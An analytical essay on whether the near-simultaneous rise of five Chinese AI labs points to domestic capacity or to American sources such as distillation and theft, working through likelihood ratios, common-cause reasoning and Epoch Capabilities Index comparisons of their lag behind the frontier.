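# What the simultaneous rise of many Chinese AI labs shows about where their capabilities come from

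## The five labs and the possible sources of their capabilities

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team are five Chinese developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Over about two years, starting in late 2024, each released models that came close to the frontier, the level of the most capable models available at the time. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had set that frontier. The five labs' nearly simultaneous rise started an argument about where their capabilities came from.

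One possible source of the labs' capabilities is China's own AI ecosystem, which Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group, described as "probably much better than people thought" in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). The other is American companies, which may have contributed unwillingly. White, the technology chief of the PyTorch Foundation, visited the labs in April 2026 and describes in *Eight Days in China* a worry in Washington that American models have in effect been subsidising Chinese ones.

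### The five labs

Zhipu is the oldest of the five labs. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing spun it out in 2019, and it goes by Z.ai outside China. Its models are called GLM, for General Language Model, a design that Zhipu first developed with a Tsinghua research group. It released GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June. In January 2025, the US government put Zhipu on its entity list, which restricts American exports to the company. A year later Zhipu listed in Hong Kong and raised about $558 million, and White counts it as the first developer of general-purpose models to go public anywhere. By July 2026, according to Gordon, investors had at times valued it above one trillion Hong Kong dollars ($127.6 billion), on 2025 revenue of $106 million.

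MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Zhipu. Computer-vision researchers left SenseTime, a Chinese image-recognition company, to start it in 2021, with money from Alibaba, Tencent and the investment firm Hillhouse, among others. It splits its effort more than the other start-ups do, selling a well-known video generator, Hailuo, alongside its text models, from MiniMax-01 to M1 and their successors. Interconnects, a newsletter that tracks open AI models, noted in 2025 that MiniMax had begun with closed models, then started to release its text models while keeping its image and video models closed.

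Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google and Meta, founded Moonshot in early 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. Its models and chatbot are called Kimi. Alibaba was an early lead investor, and in spring 2026 the venture arm of Meituan, a food-delivery company, led a $2 billion round. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reported that by October the company was worth around $50 billion and was preparing to list in Hong Kong early in 2027.

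DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer model. An early employee told White that the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was looking into chips in 2019 but could not find the people, and turned to language models after ChatGPT appeared. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023. The lab became famous at the start of 2025 with two models, V3 and R1, and released V4 in April 2026, when it had about 300 staff. It took no outside money until June 2026. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported that Liang personally put in a controlling share of that first round and that the top backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. A second round followed within months. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the company's value after that round at about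 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), a figure based on registration records because DeepSeek had not disclosed the terms.

Qwen is the only one of the five labs that is a team rather than a company. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, released the first Qwen models in 2023 and has since published nearly 400, in sizes ranging from those that run on a phone to those that need a data centre. Alibaba has reorganised the team repeatedly. In June 2026, according to *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026), it merged the laboratory that builds Qwen into a new unit, Token Foundry, which reports directly to the chief executive, Eddie Wu. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, in August, and *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) dates its successor, Qwen4-Max, to September.

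Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) shows what a parent company can do for a lab. The segment that holds the model labs and the Qwen apps lost 13.9 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in three months, on revenue of 3.3 billion yuan. Some of that money went to running a consumer app rather than to research. Still, at that rate the segment would lose as much in about a year as DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round. Alibaba also owns the data centres and a chip designer.

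The newsletter Interconnected (a different publication from Interconnects) sorts Chinese labs into independent ones, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, and in-house ones, such as Qwen. "Independent" here describes who runs a lab, and some of the independent labs share investors. Alibaba has backed both Moonshot and MiniMax, which compete with its own Qwen. Tencent has backed MiniMax and DeepSeek. Meituan led a round at Moonshot and, through affiliated firms, joined DeepSeek's second round. Not all five labs are financially separate, then, but shareholders do not necessarily pass know-how from one investment to the next, and these funding records do not indicate that any of them did.

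### How developers build a large language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. How good the model is depends on the values of its parameters, which developers set in stages.

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model. At each position, the training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce −log *p*. This penalty is near zero when the model was confident in the correct token, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. After trillions of these corrections, the model has learned grammar, facts, computer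 code and a fair amount of reasoning. It is not yet much use, because it continues a text and does not reliably answer questions.

Engineers estimate the computing power used in pre-training at about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text. Most of these labs' large models are mixtures of experts, in which only a few of the model's many sub-networks run for each piece of text, so only a fraction of the parameters are active at once. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. Six times 49 billion times 32 trillion is roughly 9 × 10²⁴ operations. For the earlier V3, DeepSeek put the cost of chip time at about $5.6 million. This widely quoted figure covers the training run of the released model but excludes earlier research and failed experiments.

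Since 2022, American export controls have kept the best Nvidia chips from Chinese buyers, so computing power is the input these labs complain about most. It is hard to establish which chips they use instead. White says that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, but also that the lab's production training still runs mostly on Nvidia hardware. Both could be true if GLM-5 was an exception, though White does not describe it as one.

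Post-training turns the raw model into one that follows instructions, writes working code and reasons through problems. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer continues training the model on example questions paired with good answers. SFT uses the same arithmetic as pre-training but far less text, so it needs little computing power. However, it needs excellent examples, which are expensive. American labs pay specialist firms to have programmers, lawyers and consultants write and grade them. Interconnected, whose author toured most of the leading labs, reports that China has no full-fledged industry of this kind, and that one team tried local data vendors and found the quality too poor to be worthwhile. An in-house lab can partly make up for this with usage data from its parent's other businesses, which an independent lab doesn't have. Labs can also get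 examples from another model, which can write millions of answers.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own attempts at a task and a scoring program grades them. In one common method, the model tries the same task several times, say sixteen, and the training program compares each attempt with the group's average, then makes the better-than-average attempts more probable and the others less so. If all sixteen fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that task. RL therefore works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason developers do SFT first. RL also needs a lot of computing power to generate the attempts, and tasks that can be scored reliably, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Developers call these practice settings "environments". White found that every lab on the tour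 had built its own RL software and environments and considered them a main difference from its rivals.

People are the input common to every stage. They choose the design, decide how much code and prose to mix in the training data, and notice when a run on thousands of chips is going wrong. The number of people involved is small. Interconnects counted 177 contributors to Qwen3, about a third as many as for Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Much of the skill is not in textbooks, and most of the Chinese engineers White met had learned to write RL infrastructure and low-level chip code on the job.

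### Where a lab can get a capability

A lab that lacks one of these inputs, or doesn't know how to combine them, can make up for it in five ways, and labs nearly always use several of them to build a real model.

A lab can do the research itself. This is lawful, and nobody else benefits until the lab publishes or its staff leave. Original work tends to leave good evidence, such as papers with experiments that compare the new method with the old, or a model with features that no earlier model had. The evidence is incomplete because labs keep some of their best methods secret, and outsiders can't tell whether a lab has a method it never published.

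A lab can also use what others have published, including research papers, shared software and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The training data and much of the training code for these models usually stay private. The usual licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, allow commercial use and modification with few conditions, so this reuse is lawful for anyone who follows the terms. Everyone with enough skill and enough chips can do it at the same time. For example, the American researcher Keller Jordan developed the training method Muon, Moonshot adapted it for very large models, and DeepSeek then adopted it for V4. The Qwen team relies on VERL, an RL program that TikTok's owner ByteDance releases for free. Citations and software credits often record such borrowing. Where they don't, it may still be detectable from the weights, because a model built on top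 of another remains statistically similar to it. In 2025, critics cited this kind of similarity to accuse Huawei of passing off a reworked Qwen model as its own, which Huawei denied.

Hiring brings in knowledge that nobody has written down. A new employee may lawfully use general skill and experience but may not bring confidential documents or break a valid contract with the last employer. Any lab can compete for the same pool of people, though each person works for one lab at a time. For example, Zhang Di, who had run development of the Kling video generator at the rival company Kuaishou, rejoined Alibaba in November 2025 to lead its video models. Careers are easy to follow through author lists, company announcements and professional profiles, but these sources do not show what knowledge a person brought to the new employer.

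Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Most of it is unobjectionable. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones that are cheaper to run, and many open-weight licences let anyone distil the model. Distillation is unauthorised when the provider's terms forbid it, and the big American labs forbid it for anyone building a competing model. A lab can do it simply by opening accounts, sending in many well-chosen questions, saving the answers, and using them as examples for SFT. Interconnected describes this as a shortcut to data, above all written-out reasoning, for labs that cannot buy such data at home. Anthropic has publicly accused several Chinese labs of unauthorised distillation.

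Distilling a model against its provider's terms is a breach of contract, but courts have not settled how far copyright or computer-misuse law also applies. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would restrict foreign companies from distilling American frontier models. Anyone who can get access to a model, directly or through resellers, can distil it, even if another lab has already asked it the same questions. The best evidence of distillation is in the provider's own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. A distilled model may also pick up its teacher's turns of phrase or even give the teacher's name as its own, but the web now contains so much AI-written text that a model can acquire such habits without deliberate distillation.

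Theft, finally, means taking unpublished weights, code or trade secrets without permission. People often call distillation theft too, but distillation gives a lab only a model's answers, not the model itself. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes theft of trade secrets a crime in the United States, and Chinese law also prohibits it. Theft requires an insider or a successful break-in, so at first only the thief and the thief's employer or client can use what was taken, and they have good reason not to share it. It can leave evidence in the victim's download records and later in court files, but it may leave none in the finished product, particularly if the thief took a method rather than a file.

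These five sources differ most in how many labs can use them at once. At least at first, only one or a few labs can use stolen weights. Many labs can use published designs and the answers of an American chatbot at the same time, so their successes are not independent of one another. A lab's own research starts out exclusive to that lab, but a country with enough trained people can have several labs doing such research in parallel. Does the success of five labs within about two years show which of these sources mattered most?

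## What several successes can show about their cause

Some observers treat the number of successful labs as evidence in itself. Written out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several Chinese labs are near the frontier.
2. Theft would have helped only one or a few of them.
3. The labs succeeded independently of one another.
4. So China's capacity to build such models is broad and domestic.

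Few people dispute premise 1, in which "near the frontier" means within several months of it on broad measures. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts only three American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. Gul argues that a country with so many labs stays in the race even if one or two fail, which is a point about competition rather than the origins of the labs' capabilities.

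Observers disagree about where the labs' skill came from. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking site Arena, told The Information after the release of Kimi K3 that Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models". Three US security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting "capabilities worth billions" from American models, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Anthropic's Claude is part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

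Premise 2 is plausible for stolen weights but less so for a stolen idea, because people who know the idea can take it with them when they change firms.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, where "independently" can mean two things. In everyday speech, two labs succeed independently if each does its own work and neither copies the other. In statistics, their successes are independent if learning that one succeeded does not change the probability that the other did. Labs can be independent in the first sense without being independent in the second. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, thinks a shortage of computing power pushed Chinese labs to find ways of running attention, the operation by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, with less computation. The same shortage affected every lab, so they could all have become more efficient at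 about the same time without any copying.

The conclusion can also be true when premise 3 is false. Suppose all five labs owe their success to graduates of the same few Chinese universities. Their successes are then not statistically independent, but the capacity behind them is still domestic, though perhaps narrower than five successes would suggest. To show that the capacity is domestic, the argument instead needs the premise that nothing from outside China improved all the labs at once.

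### Four hypotheses and a worked example

Four hypotheses cover most of the possibilities:

- Exclusive source: one lab obtained something that the others could not use, such as stolen weights, and the others had to manage without it.
- Shared American source: all the labs drew on the same thing from the United States, such as published research or the answers of American models.
- Shared domestic source: all the labs drew on the same thing in China, such as one lab's published designs or a common pool of graduates.
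- Independent capacity: each lab had enough skill, money and computing power of its own, and its chances did not depend on how the others fared.

A standard way to compare two hypotheses is to work out how probable the observed result would be if each were true. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds that a person gave the hypotheses beforehand by this ratio gives the odds that the person should hold afterwards:

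odds after = odds before × P(result if the first is true) / P(result if the second is true)

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no help in choosing between them.

The numbers here are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. If the labs' capacity was independent and each of the five had a 0.6 chance of getting near the frontier, the probability that all five did so is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078.

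Now suppose that one lab had an exclusive source, which gave it a 0.9 chance of success, while the other four had only a 0.1 chance each. The probability that all five succeed is 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or 0.00009, whichever lab had the source. Five successes are therefore about 860 times as probable under independent capacity. Someone who had thought an exclusive source a hundred times as likely as independent capacity should now think independent capacity more than eight times as likely as an exclusive source.

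Suppose a shared source had an even chance of working at all. If it worked, each lab had a 0.8 chance of getting near the frontier, and if it didn't, none did. The probability of five successes is then 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.164, roughly twice the figure for independent capacity.

A shared source makes it more likely that all five labs succeed, even though it gives each lab an overall chance of only 0.4, against 0.6 under independent capacity. This is because labs with a shared source tend to succeed or fail together, so all five succeed fairly often. Five independent labs with a chance of 0.4 each would all succeed with a probability of only 0.010, a sixteenth of the shared-source figure.

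Other assumptions give different results:

| Hypothesis | Assumed chances | Probability of five successes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent capacity | 0.6 for each lab | 0.078 |
| Independent capacity | 0.4 for each lab | 0.010 |
| Independent capacity | 0.8 for each lab | 0.328 |
| Exclusive source | 0.9 for one lab, 0.1 for four | 0.00009 |
| Exclusive source | 0.9 for two labs, 0.1 for three | 0.0008 |
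| Exclusive source | 0.9 for one lab, 0.3 for four | 0.007 |
| Exclusive source | 0.9 for one lab, 0.6 for four | 0.117 |
| Shared source | works half the time, then 0.8 for each lab | 0.164 |
| Shared source | works one time in five, then 0.8 for each lab | 0.066 |
| Shared source | works half the time, then 0.6 for each lab | 0.039 |

The case against an exclusive source holds as long as the labs without it had poor chances. If two labs shared the stolen material, the five successes would still favor independent capacity by nearly 100 to 1. If only one lab had it and the other four each had a 0.3 chance, the ratio would be about 11 to 1. At a 0.6 chance, the ratio favors the exclusive source, but four of the five labs then have independent capacity, since each can get near the frontier more often than not without stolen material. Five successes are thus strong evidence that theft by one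 lab does not explain all of them, but they are no evidence that none of the five stole anything.

The advantage of the shared source over independent capacity is much more sensitive to the assumed probabilities. It disappears if independent labs each had about a 0.7 chance of succeeding, or if the shared source worked less than about a quarter of the time. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to rely on a ratio of two.

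The number of successful labs cannot distinguish a shared American source from a shared domestic one if both were equally likely to produce those successes, because the likelihood ratio is then exactly 1. The Washington think tank SCSP, which supports the extraction view, concedes something close to this. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, its paper, warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark results alone cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

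### Common causes and copied customs

Philosophers call the idea behind this kind of inference the common cause principle, which Hans Reichenbach set out in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Suppose that two events, A and B, occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), and that neither causes the other. According to the principle, some earlier event C caused both. Reichenbach said that C "screens off" A from B, meaning that once we know whether C happened, learning whether A happened doesn't change the probability of B. In symbols, P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given C) × P(B, given C), and the same holds when C is absent.

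The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant, which serves tainted food on one night in ten. Each has an 80% chance of falling ill after tainted food and a 10% chance otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. When both are ill, there is about an 88% chance that the food was tainted.

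That leaves a 12% chance that the food was fine and the two illnesses were a coincidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle lets us infer from a repeated pattern that a kind of cause exists, but not that this cause was at work on any particular night. Its earlier entry, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (1999), opens with two geysers a mile apart that erupt irregularly but nearly always together, and there too the inference rests on many eruptions. The five labs rose together once. It would be more informative to know whether they improved soon after each new American model came out, and whether they stalled when they lost access to one.

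Screening off suggests a further test. If American models' answers were the main common cause, labs that used more of them should have done better, other things being equal. By Anthropic's count, which SCSP reproduces, Alibaba used Claude nearly two hundred times as much as DeepSeek did, yet both labs got near the frontier. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the shared American source explanation, in which Claude's answers helped every lab about equally. But Anthropic can count only the use it detects, and DeepSeek may have relied on other companies' models.

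Several successes can also have more than one common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when events share two causes, accounting for only one leaves them correlated because of the other. Suppose that the five labs all trained on American models' answers and hired graduates of Chinese universities. An analyst who allowed perfectly for distillation would still find the labs rising together, and might wrongly take the remaining correlation as proof of independent skill.

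Anthropologists ran into a similar difficulty in the 1880s. Edward Tylor had compared customs of marriage and descent in some 350 societies and concluded that societies pass through a regular sequence of stages as they grow more complex. Francis Galton objected that many of these societies might have borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from the same ancestors. As *Parasites and politics* summarises his point, such customs are copies of one original rather than independent results of the same cause. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem. It also affects modern statistics. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* points out that researchers routinely treat each country as a separate data point, even though countries are not independent.

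AI labs borrow in the same way. Moonshot and DeepSeek both use Muon, an American training method. Adapting it to very large models took skill, but their shared use of Muon is evidence that both labs adopted the same invention rather than discovering it independently.

One way to address Galton's problem is to trace how a custom spread. Both the British and the Japanese eat battered, deep-fried seafood, and the technique seems to have come from the Moors of medieval Spain and Portugal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sephardic Jews took it to Britain and Portuguese traders took it to Japan. Two countries are too few to show a statistical correlation, so the evidence for a common origin has to be historical. For the five labs, the equivalent evidence is in papers, software credits, access logs and the careers of their staff.

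### How many independent cases five labs are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much information related cases contain. If *n* cases have a correlation of *r* with one another, the effective number of independent cases is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five labs count as five when *r* is 0 and as one when *r* is 1, because each then repeats the others. When *r* is 0.6, they count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5.

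The formula comes from studies that sample people or animals in groups. Cows from the same farm tend to be more alike than cows from different farms. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that a sample from one farm therefore contains less information than a sample of the same size from the whole population. Researchers call the denominator the design effect, and multiply a study's planned sample size by it to compensate. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines *r* as the share of the total variation that lies between groups, and notes that the calculation assumes groups of equal size.

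The formula describes how precisely a grouped sample measures an average. It does not give the odds that one explanation of the labs' success is right. Calculating *r* would take data from several countries, on failures as well as successes, and here there are only five successes from one country. The value of 0.6 is therefore an assumption, and it is high compared with values in educational research, where the formula is usually applied. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in that field lie between 0 and 0.2. At 0.2, five labs would count as 2.8.

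Still, a correlation of 0.6 is plausible for labs with a powerful shared source. In the worked example, the source works half the time and, when it does, gives each lab a 0.8 chance of success. Any two labs therefore both succeed with probability 0.32, compared with 0.16 if they were independent and each had the same overall chance of 0.4. That difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67, so five labs count as about 1.4 independent ones.

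### The labs missing from the count

The calculations so far are all flawed because they start from five labs that observers chose for their success, when a fair test would start from every lab that tried.

Suppose that twenty labs tried and exactly five got near the frontier. A 0.6 chance per lab now fits poorly, since it would produce twelve successes on average and exactly five only about once in 770 trials. The best-fitting independent chance is 0.25, which gives exactly five successes a probability of 0.20. With an exclusive source, one lab has a 0.9 chance and the other nineteen have a 0.1 chance each. Those nineteen produce about two successes on average, and the probability of exactly five among all twenty is 0.074. The ratio against an exclusive source therefore falls from 860 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, although the five successful labs are the same. The shared source also loses its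 small advantage over independent capacity. If it works half the time and then gives each lab a 0.25 chance, the probability of exactly five successes is 0.10, half the figure for independent capacity.

How many Chinese labs tried is hard to determine. Gul lists ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan among the companies with their own families of models. Some once-prominent labs have fallen back, and leaving them out makes success look more common than it was. But some companies outside the five have done well. ByteDance's video generator Seedance is among the most capable of its kind, and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 was among the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter within weeks of its release. Heavy use may reflect a low price as much as ability, and a good video generator is weak evidence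 of skill at building language models, so the number of successes depends on how success is measured as well as on which labs are counted.

The number of successes also depends on when labs are counted. A lab that came near the frontier once and then fell back is a success only if labs don't have to stay there to count. Counting each lab at its best moment makes the field look stronger than it was on any one day.

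### When several explanations are true together

A real lab can fit several of the hypotheses that the worked example treats as rivals. It might write its own chip code, take its model design from another Chinese lab's paper, and fine-tune the model on answers from Claude. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore divides Chinese labs' abilities into two components. The homegrown component comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The US-derived component comes from smuggled computing power, distillation from American models, RL environments bought from the United States, espionage, returning researchers, and the help American models give their users.

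This division classifies inputs by where they came from, not by whether the lab obtained them lawfully or whether other labs could use them too. It puts espionage and returning researchers in the same item, and counts both distillation and stolen weights as US-derived. It suits tilmanr and Schaeffer's question of how far behind Chinese labs would be if American companies slowed down, because that depends more on which inputs the labs would lose than on who deserves credit for past models.

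The benefits of distillation and of a lab's own skill may not simply add together. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation can give a lab with little computing power a real boost, but the lab will probably still have to build its own RL environments and do its own RL training. A lab without the skill to do this would gain less from distillation.

A last example, with invented numbers, shows why this makes credit hard to divide. Suppose a lab would have a 0.2 chance of getting near the frontier with homegrown inputs alone, 0.1 with US-derived inputs alone, and 0.8 with both. Removing the US-derived inputs lowers the lab's chance by 0.6, and removing the homegrown ones lowers it by 0.7. Most of the lab's chance therefore depends on the US-derived inputs, and most of it also depends on the homegrown ones. The two reductions add up to 1.3, which is more than the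 0.8 being divided.

Labs may also use an input they don't need. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese experts could write training data as good as the data Western labs buy, and suggests that Chinese labs distil mainly because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing people. If so, cutting off American models would raise the labs' expenses and slow them down but leave most of their ability intact. However, the researcher admits to knowing little about China's data industry, and the Chinese team that had tried local vendors found their work too poor to be worth buying. Chinese suppliers might improve if labs had no alternative, but it is unknown how quickly.

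## How close the labs are to the frontier, and how their order has changed

How well Premise 1, that several Chinese labs are near the frontier, holds depends on the lab and the measure. The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because it puts old and new models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks.

Epoch AI assumes that every model has a single underlying capability *C*, and that every benchmark, or standard test, has a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*. The expected score is then

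1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores, sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and leaves out any model with fewer than four results. Each new result goes into the same calculation, so it can change existing capability scores. The blogger scaling01 calculated 155.5 for Kimi K3 from the first results in July (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). By 1 September, Epoch AI's score for it was 157.3.

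The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. One point therefore represents about 26 days of progress at the frontier.

### Releases since DeepSeek-R1

These are Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column is the number of months from when an American model first scored as high to when the Chinese model came out.

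| Release | Model | ECI | Best American score at the time | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 142.7 (o1) | 1.1 |
| 28 Apr 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 139.6 | 147.1 (o3) | 4.3 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated | 142.0 | 147.1 (o3) | 5.3 |
| 12 Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | 140.6 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 6.8 |
| 25 Jul 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 3.3 |
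| 29 Sep 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 145.0 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 5.5 |
| 30 Sep 2025 | GLM-4.6 | 141.3 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 9.4 |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 150.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 6.7 |
| 1 Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7.5 |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 5.7 |
| 11 Feb 2026 | GLM-5 | 146.2 | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 9.9 |
| 12 Feb 2026 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 146.8 | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 9.9 |
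| 31 Mar 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.4 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 7.8 |
| 7 Apr 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 4.6 |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 5.0 |
| 24 Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.2 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 8.5 |
| 19 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 5.2 |
| 1 Jun 2026 | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 9.8 |
| 16 Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 6.9 |
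| 16 Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.4 |
| 2 Aug 2026 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.9 |
| 13 Aug 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, updated | 155.2 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 6.2 |

At the start of September, only OpenAI and Anthropic had models that scored above Kimi K3. Google's highest score was 157.1, and Meta's and xAI's were lower. So the best Chinese labs had caught up with Google, Meta and xAI.

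Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were four to six months behind the frontier with their latest releases, and Zhipu was about seven months behind. MiniMax was almost ten months behind with M3. Epoch AI's 90% interval for M3 runs from 143.4 to 150.5, and even a score of 150.5 would have put MiniMax more than six months behind. On this measure, four of the five labs are near the frontier, and it is doubtful whether MiniMax is.

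The labs' lag did not shrink steadily. The first lag in the table is the smallest, because OpenAI had released o1 only five weeks before DeepSeek released R1. That figure probably understates how far behind DeepSeek was. The lag was 4.3 months if counted from o1-mini, the last record-setting American model that R1 had passed. thezvi puts the overall lag at roughly eight months and says DeepSeek had quickly matched a few conspicuous features.

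### Estimates of the gap in months

Published estimates of the gap run from about one month to nine. Much of the spread comes from when and how people measure.

The measured gap can change by months depending only on the day it is measured. As thezvi remarks, Chinese labs look a day further behind every day that they release nothing, and then seem to catch up all at once. Headlines about China catching up nearly always appear on the days of such releases. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, and an American model had reached its score 7.1 months earlier. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the gap fell to 4.4 months.

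The estimated gap also depends on how it is calculated. No American model has exactly Kimi K3's score, so scaling01 used the nearest ones below and above it, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and got a range of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's later, higher score for K3 still falls between those two models, so the range doesn't change. Using K3's earlier, lower score, scaling01 also drew a trend line through each country's best models and got 6.1 months. The trend line reduces the effect of lucky release dates, but it also hides any real break in the trend.

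The estimated gap depends most on the choice of test. On the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scaling01's first method put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Well over half of that index is fairly short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, and K3 is strong at both. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

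DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier, but its ECI score implies a gap of at least 8.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests also suggest a larger gap than DeepSeek's estimate. On one long simulated attack, thezvi reports, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not the best at hacking even when new. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. On narrower hacking tasks, the Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months before K3, down from six to ten a year earlier.

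Averages over longer periods are similar. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American. Epoch AI's four-month figure for 2026 compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and Mozilla's estimate is also four months. Epoch AI puts the same open-weight gap at eight ECI points, which would be nearly seven months at the usual pace of progress. The four-month and eight-point figures can both be right, because the top score rises in jumps, and a model just short of one jump may be many points behind the newest leader.

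These estimates are all of how long ago the frontier was where Chinese labs are now. scaling01 also used trend lines to estimate how long Chinese labs will need to reach Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release generally. The result was 11 months for Chinese labs as a group and 8.6 for Moonshot alone. Zhipu's founder was more hopeful. According to Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, he told Elon Musk in June that China would match Claude Fable 5 within the year.

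The frontier has moved a long way since then. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Astra's score in the newsletter is 169, so the scale shifted between the two publications and the new scores are not exactly comparable with those in the table.

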